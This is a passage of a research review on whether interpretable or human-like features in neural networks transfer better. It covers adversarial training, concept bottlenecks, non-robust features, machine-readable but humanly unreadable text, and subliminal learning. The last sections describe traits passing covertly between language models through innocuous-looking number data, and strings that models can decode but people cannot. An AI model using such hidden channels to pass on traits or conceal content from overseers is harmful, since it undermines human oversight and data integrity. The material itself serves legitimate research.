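Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its performance on others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, use SAE features to predict how much, before any fine-tuning takes place:

1. Run the model on problems from the fine-tuning data, with and without a few worked solutions in the prompt. Record the 100 SAE features that change most. These stand in for the features that fine-tuning will change.
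2. Run the model on questions from another subject, such as law, with and without worked examples from that subject.
3. Add up the squared changes in the 100 features and average over the questions:

transferability score = average of the sum over the 100 features of (zⱼ with examples − zⱼ without examples)²

A high score means that the subject relies on features that fine-tuning is likely to change. For Qwen2.5-7B and a set of 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 features predicted to change were among the 100 that changed most during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model's performance was 9.8% lower in engineering but only about 0.2% lower in law.

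Across subjects, the score correlated above 0.75 with the size of the performance change in each of three models. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on code or health data instead, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.71. These figures may be too high, because the mathematics tests used the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. The score also predicts only the size of a change, not whether performance will rise or fall. For reinforcement learning, it worked poorly unless the researchers used the features that had changed, which they could know only after training.

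Zhang and colleagues credit the interpretability of SAE features, but their method never uses a description of a feature. It depends on fine-tuning affecting a small, predictable set of features. The prediction was much less accurate for raw coordinates, but those are an arbitrary set of axes in the residual stream. The researchers could test whether describability matters by calculating the score once using features with high detection scores and once using features with low ones.

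*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses SAE features to limit the side effects rather than predict them. It fine-tunes CLIP, a model that relates images to text, while constraining how CLIP's representation can change in a fixed SAE's feature space. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the method's average accuracy was 0.2 percentage points higher than that of WiSE-FT, another robust fine-tuning method. It also had the highest average accuracy on four other image datasets. The constraint could help even if nobody could describe the features, so testing whether interpretability matters would require a comparison with opaque directions that constrain the changes equally.

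## Whether models with more human-like features transfer better

Other studies compare whole models, rather than features or classifiers built on them, to test whether models with more human-like features do better on new tasks and shifted data. In some, researchers trained models in a way that made their features more human-like, while in others they compared existing models that happened to differ. Almost all of this work is on image models.

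"Human-like" can mean several things here, none quite the same as interpretability. A model's features may look meaningful when researchers visualize them, it may base its predictions on concepts that people have named, or the similarities it computes between objects may match people's judgments.

Like whole-layer similarity scores, results about whole models don't show which features are responsible for transfer. If a model with more interpretable features does better on new tasks, its advantage could come from its opaque features or from some other difference in training.

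### Adversarial training

A tiny change to an image, often too faint for people to notice, can make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training makes networks resist such changes. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images, while adversarial training minimizes

average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its label and δ is a change to the image, of size at most ε. At each step, the procedure searches for the change that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Researchers call the resulting network robust.

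Suppose an image has two cues to its class. The object's outline has a value of 1 or −1 and indicates the right class 90% of the time. A faint pattern of pixels has a value of 0.01 or −0.01 and is always right. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can rely on the faint pattern and reach 100% accuracy. But a change of 0.05 can reverse the pattern but not the outline, so adversarial training produces a robust classifier that relies on the outline and is 90% accurate. If the pattern is unrelated to the class in a new dataset and the outline is as reliable as before, the robust classifier will still be right 90% of the time, and the ordinary one will be right 50% of the time.

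Robust networks also have features that look more meaningful. When researchers adjust an image of noise until it strongly activates a feature in a robust network, the result tends to contain recognizable shapes and textures. With an ordinary network, the result looks patternless unless they constrain the image.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted robust and ordinary ImageNet classifiers to 12 other datasets. They either froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its second-to-last layer, or fine-tuned all its weights. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

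| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

The robust networks did better on average, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Their advantage was about 5 percentage points with frozen features (2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets) and less than 1 point with full fine-tuning. The comparison somewhat favours the robust networks, because the researchers chose the best ε for each dataset and ordinary networks have no such setting to tune.

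The CIFAR results may have more to do with resolution than with human-like features. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they have little fine detail even when enlarged to ImageNet's size. The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. When Salman and colleagues shrank every dataset to CIFAR's resolution and enlarged it again, robust training affected the datasets much more similarly. A network that ignores fine detail should do relatively well on images that have little of it, whether or not people can describe the network's features.

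Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion from 14,400 models, each fine-tuned from one of four ImageNet networks. The robust networks' advantage was largest when there were few new training images. It was also largest on the datasets least like ImageNet, which were house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters. This fits the idea that ordinary networks rely more on quirks of their original training data.

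The robust networks also relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do. On Stylized ImageNet, which changes the textures of photographs but mostly preserves the shapes, a robust network was 20.1% accurate without further training and an ordinary one was 11.4% accurate. After fine-tuning on these images, the robust network reached 64.2% and the ordinary one 36.1%. However, relying on shape could improve transfer even if nobody could describe the features the network used to represent shapes.

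Utrera and colleagues also estimated how much each training image influenced the prediction for each test image. They concluded that robust networks capture more of what the images in a class have in common, which they think partly explains the better transfer. But the robust networks were also more accurate after fine-tuning, and an accurate classifier's predictions are likely to be influenced by training images from the right class, whatever its features. Neither this study nor the one by Salman and colleagues measured whether people could describe individual features.

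The benefit also depends on how researchers limit the change δ. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier limited the change to each pixel and found that a robust ImageNet network did worse than an ordinary one on both CIFAR datasets. Utrera and colleagues got their best results by limiting the overall length of the change instead.

### Predicting through named concepts

Adversarial training affects interpretability indirectly. A concept bottleneck model has interpretability built in, because it must base its prediction on concepts that people have chosen and labelled. To identify a bird, for example, one part of the network predicts attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and another part predicts the species from those attributes alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained the two parts either separately or together. In the second case, they minimized

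loss = species loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ controls how closely the attributes have to match the human labels. The data were 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for 112 attributes.

They then created a version of the dataset in which the background was misleading. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background, using a different type of place for each species. In the test images they shuffled the places, so a species that had always appeared in a forest might now appear in a coffee shop. These were the error rates:

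| Model | Original photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models did worse on the original photographs but much better when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds in training. If 50 species have black wings, a network would have to learn 50 types of place to predict black wings from the background, which is harder than learning to recognize the wings.

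This explanation requires attributes that are visible in the bird and shared by several species, but they don't need to have names. A feather pattern that birdwatchers had never noticed would work just as well if somebody could supply the labels. Koh and colleagues also caution that robustness depends on the choice of concepts and the type of shift, and they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set to help. An attribute such as "near water" would have made the model more dependent on the background.

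The bottleneck models also had 112 extra labels per image to learn from. Koh and colleagues trained another network that predicted the attributes as a side task but didn't have to base its final prediction on them. It had the lowest error on the original photographs, 16.2%, but they didn't include it in the test with shuffled backgrounds. Including it would have helped separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the extra labels.

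Their mathematical analysis also suggests that describability isn't what matters. For linear regression with plenty of data, they derived this limit:

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ [ (k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C² ] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, and the noise has variance 1 in the final labels and 0.1 in the concept labels. The bottleneck's excess error, meaning the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is then at most a tenth of the standard model's. If the concept labels are as noisy as the final ones, the limit rises to about half. The bottleneck helps because there are few concepts and their labels are reliable. But in practice, people can usually supply reliable labels only for concepts they understand.

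### Information that bypasses the concepts

A set of named concepts may leave out information that the task requires. Many later models therefore let some information bypass the concepts, which researchers call leakage. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) examines how leakage affects models when an expert corrects their concept predictions on images that differ from the training data.

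In a plain bottleneck model, correcting every concept removes the effect of the shift, because the second part of the network then receives the same input whether the photograph was clean or noisy. Models with a bypass were more accurate on familiar images when the concepts were incomplete. On noisy images, however, they remained much less accurate than on clean ones even after the expert had corrected every concept. The bypass still carried unnamed information from the noisy image, and the second part of the network had not been trained on anything like it.

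The apparent advantage of named over unnamed information under distribution shift comes from an unfair comparison. The expert supplies the true value of every concept, so the model doesn't have to predict the named information from the shifted data. The result does show a practical advantage of interpretable features, since people can correct them when the model gets them wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a model that reduces its use of unnamed information when its concept predictions are uncertain. It represents each concept as

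fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × unnamed part

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is the uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.99 the model keeps about 92% of the unnamed part, at p = 0.9 about 53%, and at p = 0.5 none of it. This works because concept predictions tend to be less certain on shifted images. The model benefited from corrections on both familiar and shifted images, with or without a complete set of concepts. Unnamed information can therefore be worth keeping, provided the model can tell when to stop relying on it.

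### Training models on human similarity judgements

Instead of specifying concepts, researchers can train a model to find the same things similar as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this in three steps:

1. They took judgements in which people had seen three objects and picked the odd one out. They fitted a linear map to the activations of a large image model, the teacher, so that its choices and its uncertainty matched people's. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, close to the 67% that the noise in human answers allows.
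2. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters using the adjusted teacher. From these they drew 10 million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to pick each as the odd one out.
3. They fine-tuned other image models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

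Before this training, one student represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented lizards as similar to other animals.

The students also transferred better. In 32 of 40 tests, fine-tuning improved their accuracy at classifying images from one labelled example per class. All of them improved on BREEDS, which tests classifiers on subtypes they weren't trained on, such as poodles after learning "dog" from Dalmatians. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

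The students learned from both a strong teacher and human judgements, so either could be responsible. In the longer 2024 version of the paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with the teacher as it was before being adjusted to human judgements. The table shows how often each student agreed with people on odd-one-out questions about very different kinds of object, where guessing would give 33%.

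| Student | Before fine-tuning | Original teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer (ViT-B) | 36% | 56% | 68% |
| SigLIP | 47% | 52% | 68% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% |

For the standard vision transformer, the original teacher alone produced almost two thirds of the gain in agreement with people. For DINOv2, it made agreement worse, so the whole gain depended on the human judgements. These figures don't measure how well the models' features transfer.

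Muttenthaler and colleagues think the human judgements mattered more to the BREEDS results than the teacher did, because even the teacher model improved when they fine-tuned it in the same way. But BREEDS and the sets of three photographs used for fine-tuning both come from ImageNet, so a student may have learned to group poodles with Dalmatians before the BREEDS test began. A network that started from random weights and learned only from these sets matched the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS datasets, so the sets must contain a lot of information about ImageNet's categories.

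Different ways of making a network more human-like also help with different shifts. The 2024 version compares a standard vision transformer with one trained adversarially and one trained on the human-adjusted judgements. On ImageNet-A, adversarial training lowered accuracy from the standard network's 11.3% to 8.8%, while training on the judgements raised it to 15.2%. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, adversarial training raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.7%, and training on the judgements raised it to only 40.2%. If both methods worked by making features more interpretable in general, one would expect their effects to be more alike.

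### The U-shaped relation between human-likeness and transfer

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared existing models in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They predicted that models very similar or very dissimilar to people should learn better from a few examples than models in between.

1. Describe a representation by its answers to questions of the form "is object *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?" The alignment of two representations is the share of questions on which they agree.

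2. Suppose a teacher wants to tell a learner where a new object belongs among *n* familiar ones, in a space of *d* dimensions, and can only answer such questions. If their representations agree completely, the learner needs on the order of d log n answers.

3. If they disagree on a fraction ε of the questions, each answer is like a bit sent over a noisy line that flips it with probability ε. Information theory gives the useful information per answer as C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

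4. The learner therefore needs on the order of (d log n)/C answers.

With 10% disagreement, C is 0.53 and the learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with full agreement. With 30% disagreement it needs about 8.4 times as many, and with 50% the answers are useless. With 90% disagreement it again needs about 1.9 times as many, because reversing every answer makes 90% of them right. Human labels also convey which things belong together, so the same argument should apply to a model that learns from them.

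Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 image models aligned with people, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The relation between alignment and accuracy after learning from a few examples was roughly U-shaped, so the most and least aligned models tended to do better than those in between. The pattern also appeared under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, the five most aligned models averaged 59.9% accuracy, the five closest to average alignment averaged 10.3%, and the five least aligned averaged 30.9%. On renditions of ImageNet objects, the figures were 61.6%, 39.2% and 51.3%.

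The theory predicts that the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement, so it can explain the left side only if the least aligned models disagree with people on more than half the questions. But the researchers tested for a U centred on the average alignment of the 491 models, which could be well above 50%. The left side may therefore have a different cause. The models in the BEiT family all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, and something else about their design or training could explain both.

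The relation is also fairly weak. Alignment explained about 20% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one example per class, and less for pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, which look less like the images in the similarity judgements. The U-shaped measure correlated only 0.24 with accuracy on ImageNet-A after adjusting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that resembling people may be enough for good transfer but isn't necessary. They expect it to help less in areas where human intuitions are poor, such as protein folding.

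Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, found an even weaker relation with robustness to adversarial changes. They compared 118 image models on 106 benchmarks, some of which measure similarity to brain recordings or human behavior. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behavior explained about 7% for the smallest changes and had no statistically significant relation with robustness to larger ones. Several benchmarks that measure how models respond to texture and shape predicted robustness much better. This result matches Utrera and colleagues' finding about shape and suggests that specific similarities to people matter more than overall resemblance.

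### Measuring how interpretable whole models are

Similarity to humans is only a proxy for interpretability. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured interpretability directly for about 6,000 SAE features from six vision transformers. Two of the models were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large datasets without such labels.

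Earlier studies had shown people images that strongly activate a feature and asked which of two new images would also activate it. Colin and colleagues found that people could sometimes guess the answer by elimination. When they replaced the strongly activating images with ones that revealed almost nothing about the feature, people were still right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. Raw scores from different models therefore weren't comparable.

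In the new tests, people studied images that strongly activate a feature, with maps of where it was active. Some then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. On this test, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement between descriptions |
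|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.52 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.49 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.44 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.46 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.43 |

All four foundation models had less interpretable features than ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed useful features that people can't easily understand. But the test also favored the label-trained models. The features came from ImageNet photographs, and the researchers chose the ones that mattered most for predicting ImageNet's human-defined categories. The label-trained models had learned to make the same kinds of distinctions.

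More interpretable models didn't do better on other tasks. The correlation between the location score and accuracy was −0.48 for ImageNet classification, −0.54 for dividing images into labelled regions, and 0.12 for grouping the parts of an object. None of these correlations was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

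Six models are far too few to support that conclusion. A correlation across six models has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a study this small would usually miss a true correlation of 0.5, whether positive or negative. By a rough calculation, the ImageNet result is compatible with any correlation from −0.93 to 0.54. The models also differ in training data and training objective, either of which could affect both interpretability and accuracy. The study doesn't support the idea that models with more interpretable features transfer better, but it can't rule it out.

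Two other properties correlated significantly with the location score. Features were more interpretable in models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions (0.91), and in models that matched human judgements about which broad kinds of object are similar (0.84). These results also come from only six models, and the researchers tested many correlations, so one or both could be due to chance.

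The second correlation suggests that training on human similarity judgements might make features more interpretable. Researchers could check this by running Colin and colleagues' tests on Muttenthaler and colleagues' student models, trained with and without the human adjustment to the teacher. The two versions of each student have the same architecture, start from the same weights and learn by the same method, so they differ much less than the six models do. If the human-adjusted version had more interpretable features and transferred better, that would be stronger evidence that interpretability and transfer are linked. But the adjustment also changes how the network groups categories, which could improve transfer by itself.

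## Opaque signals that transfer and opaque signals that do not

Unlike comparisons of whole models, some experiments separate interpretable features from opaque ones. They give a network data in which the only useful signal is one people can't see or read. If a second network can use that signal, a feature doesn't have to be interpretable to transfer.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

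Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

- Useful: the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0
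- Robustly useful: the average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] is at least γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is a change to the image, small enough that people would barely notice it. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, because such changes can cancel or reverse its connection with the label. The definitions don't mention people, but a feature that an invisible change can reverse must depend on details that people don't see.

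Many weak cues can add up to a feature that is accurate but fails under a small shift. Suppose an image contains 100 independent cues, each with a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. One cue predicts the label correctly about 54% of the time. The sum of all 100 has a mean of 100 × 0.1 = 10 and a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so it is correct about 84% of the time. If every cue then shifts by 0.2 against the label, a fifth of its standard deviation, the mean of the sum falls from 10 to −10 and accuracy drops to about 16%. A single strong cue with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would also start at about 84%, but the same shift would reduce its accuracy only to about 79%.

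To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else was useful:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on normal photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a new class, such as "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly until the classifier labels the photograph "cat". To a person, it still shows a dog.
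4. Add the changed photograph to a new training set with the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat and every cat a bird. These were the accuracies on ordinary photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
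|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on either dataset, so the new networks learned a lot from images that would look mislabelled to people.

One objection is that changing an image towards "cat" may also make its visible content very slightly more cat-like. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in the random version and found that it could account for only a little accuracy. The fixed version is a stricter control because, if every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible content will classify ordinary dogs as cats, and leakage would have to overcome that strong signal in the wrong direction.

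Other networks can also learn the signal. Ilyas and colleagues altered images using a ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained five architectures on them. The better an architecture did on ordinary photographs after this training, the more often images altered using the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This fits the view that different networks learn many of the same imperceptible patterns from the data.

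But some imperceptible changes are specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who designed changes that fooled one network but not others, and found that a new network couldn't learn to classify well from them. Imperceptible patterns therefore seem to include both accidents of a particular network and real regularities in the data, and only the regularities transfer.

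This is strong evidence that opaque features can recur across models. It doesn't show that they still work under distribution shift, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the originals. On new datasets, adversarially trained networks, which rely less on these features, did somewhat better than ordinary ones.

### Whether the patterns depend on how a network learns

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should be useful however a network learns. They adjusted images of noise until a trained classifier's activations matched those for a real photograph. The resulting images contained recognizable shapes when the classifier was adversarially trained, but still looked like noise when it was trained in the ordinary way.

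Li and colleagues then trained networks on each kind of image by four methods. Supervised learning uses labels. The other three methods do not use labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion removes added noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of a network trained on the original images with the same method.

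On CIFAR-10, the recognizable images scored at least 0.79 with every method, while the noise-like images scored as low as 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the recognizable images scored 0.88 with supervised learning and 0.86 with diffusion, while the noise-like images scored 0.65 and 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

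The comparison is somewhat biased against the noise-like images. A supervised network can learn from the labels which faint patterns matter, while a network that fills in missing patches has to predict the image's contents, which here are mostly noise. The images also came from a supervised classifier, so they contain patterns that supervised classifiers use. Extracting images from a contrastive network and training other contrastive networks on them would show whether each method has its own transferable opaque features.

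Li and colleagues' other main result avoids part of this problem. Images changed to fool a network trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another, which suggests that the networks use different imperceptible patterns even when they all learned from normal photographs.

They also found that networks trained on the recognizable images weren't very robust when tested with stronger attacks. The two sets of images therefore differ more clearly in how recognizable they are than in how robust, which makes the comparison more relevant to interpretability.

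### Fragments of recognizable patterns

Non-robust features may also be less strange than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of them respond to small parts of recognizable patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A change to such a part would look meaningless to a person.

They trained classifiers on datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images rebuilt to preserve only the features of an adversarially trained network. The classifiers did better than guessing, which suggests that non-robust features are related to recognizable content. At one level of robustness, on a nine-class version of ImageNet where guessing gives 11.1%, a classifier trained on random new classes was 28.6% accurate and one trained on fixed new classes was 24.4%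 accurate. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the figures were 23.4% and 14.3%.

So some of what people can't interpret overlaps with what they can. But on CIFAR-10, the effect nearly disappeared at some levels of robustness for the classifier trained on fixed new classes, so fragments probably don't explain all the non-robust features there.

In a second paper, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), the same researchers asked which networks have the most widely shared features. They changed photographs so that a ResNet-50 assigned each one a chosen wrong class, then checked how often other networks assigned the same class. When they do, the networks probably use similar information in a similar way. The researchers repeated this with ResNet-50s trained to resist changes of different sizes ε. These are some of the success rates:

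| Network tested | Ordinary source | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The ordinary network's features had little effect on the two transformers, which limits how universal non-robust features can be. Slightly robust networks did much better on all three. Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every network they tested, which is not true of any ordinary network.

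More robustness didn't always help, however. On VGG16, the network with ε = 1 did worse than the one with ε = 0.1. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks rely on. If so, a network that uses both kinds of feature overlaps most with other networks, and one trained to rely only on recognizable patterns would miss some of the opaque features that other networks share.

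### Text that people can't read

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for a similar effect in text. They shuffled the words of an ordinary passage and inserted special characters. Then they repeatedly swapped single tokens, each time keeping the version from which the models Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B were most likely to reconstruct the original. In one example, a sentence about a company's stock price became a jumble of code fragments, broken words and punctuation.

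The researchers gave these strings to five models that had played no part in the search, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of questions was about invented facts, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 simple mathematics problems. These were the average accuracies:

| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Mathematics |
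|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable string from the search | 80% | 54% |

The models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the mathematics. The signal is therefore not specific to the two models used in the search.

But these percentages overstate how much of the signal is opaque. The shuffled words alone preserved more than half of the accuracy on the invented facts and almost a third on the mathematics. The search recovered about 59% of what shuffling had lost on the facts and 44% on the mathematics. The strings also still contain many of the important words, such as "stock", "price", "Inc." and "20%" in the stock-price string. Duan and colleagues found that models read such strings by ignoring the irrelevant tokens and inferring how the relevant ones fit together, which a patient person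 could probably do to some extent too.

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on about 1,000 instructions converted into unreadable strings, paired with the original answers. In direct comparisons, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against models trained on readable instructions. They may have learned mostly from the answers, though, rather than from the unreadable text. On one common-sense test, Llama 3 8B scored 53.0% after training with readable instructions, 57.9% after training with unreadable ones, and 60.4% after training with the instructions left blank.

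The question-answering results are better evidence because a model needs the passage to answer the questions. They show that several language models can extract the same meaning from a form people find unreadable. The meaning is ordinary, so this case is quite different from a feature for which people have no concept.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, a phenomenon that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one language model passes on a preference to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

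1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Have it continue thousands of sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student often named cats when it and the teacher came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones.

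They offered a theoretical explanation, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, training it on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The argument for a single small training step goes roughly as follows.

1. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how strongly each weight affects the output.

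2. Suppose the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs. With learning rate η, its weights change by about ηJᵀJΔ.

3. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the preference.

Suppose the model has two weights, both starting at 1, and its liking for cats equals the first weight. Its output on a number prompt is three times the first weight plus the second, or 4. The teacher's first weight has risen to 1.2, so its output is 4.6. If the student learns to produce 4.6 by gradient descent, its weights become 1.18 and 1.06. Training on a single number has given it most of the teacher's increase in liking for cats. In another model, whose output on number prompts depended only on the second weight, learning to produce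 4.6 would leave the liking for cats unchanged.

This explanation assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but many experiments only give the teacher an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction acts largely like a steering vector. They calculated the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction. Removing this direction while the teacher generated numbers almost eliminated the effect on the student. Fine-tuning changed the student along a similar direction, and undoing that change removed more than half of the student's new preference.

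The same researchers trained students on data from teachers steered with random directions and randomly chosen SAE directions. The students learned those directions too, although only directions with a recognizable meaning produced a recognizable change in behavior. So a direction can transfer between copies of one model even if no one can describe it. This experiment comes closer to comparing interpretable and opaque directions than most steering vector studies do, but it doesn't show that the two kinds transfer equally well.

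Blank and colleagues also explain why the numbers transmit traits poorly between models. Steering a model towards cats has some effects that most models would share, such as more talk of cats, and some that are specific to that model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Only the model-specific effects remain in the filtered data. When the researchers steered OLMo 3 with its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen2.5 had produced under the same trait.

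If the link between cats and numbers is an accident of one model's weights, adding random noise to those weights might strengthen it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The student's change in preference was 1.9 times as large as without the noise in a Gemma model, and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. If the numbers had encoded real associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. The noise might also have made the models easier to change by fine-tuning, but the result fits the other evidence well.

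Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues on one point. They found that students imitated the teacher's steering vector only when the researchers had steered the teacher, not when they had given it an instruction. The two studies used different models and measured activations at different positions in the text, so it is unclear how widely the steering-vector account applies.

### Whether subliminal learning depends on the fine-tuning method

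Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a weight matrix W₀ freely, LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank *r* limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, and α scales the change. In experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, transfer was strongest at a medium rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It was weaker at higher and lower ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

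Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student fine-tuned with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt, and in 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Switching off the fine-tuned changes at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

The claim about LoRA was wrong. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With a suitable rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned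 student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning too.

Feng and colleagues think that the preference is a simple way for the student to fit the numbers. A student with many adjustable weights and little data can memorize the sequences instead, while a low rank or more data makes the simple solution more likely. The fine-tuning method therefore affects how much data the transfer needs, but not whether it can happen. Their results mostly don't address the role of the system prompt, so the signal still seems fragile in that respect.

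### Subliminal learning between different models

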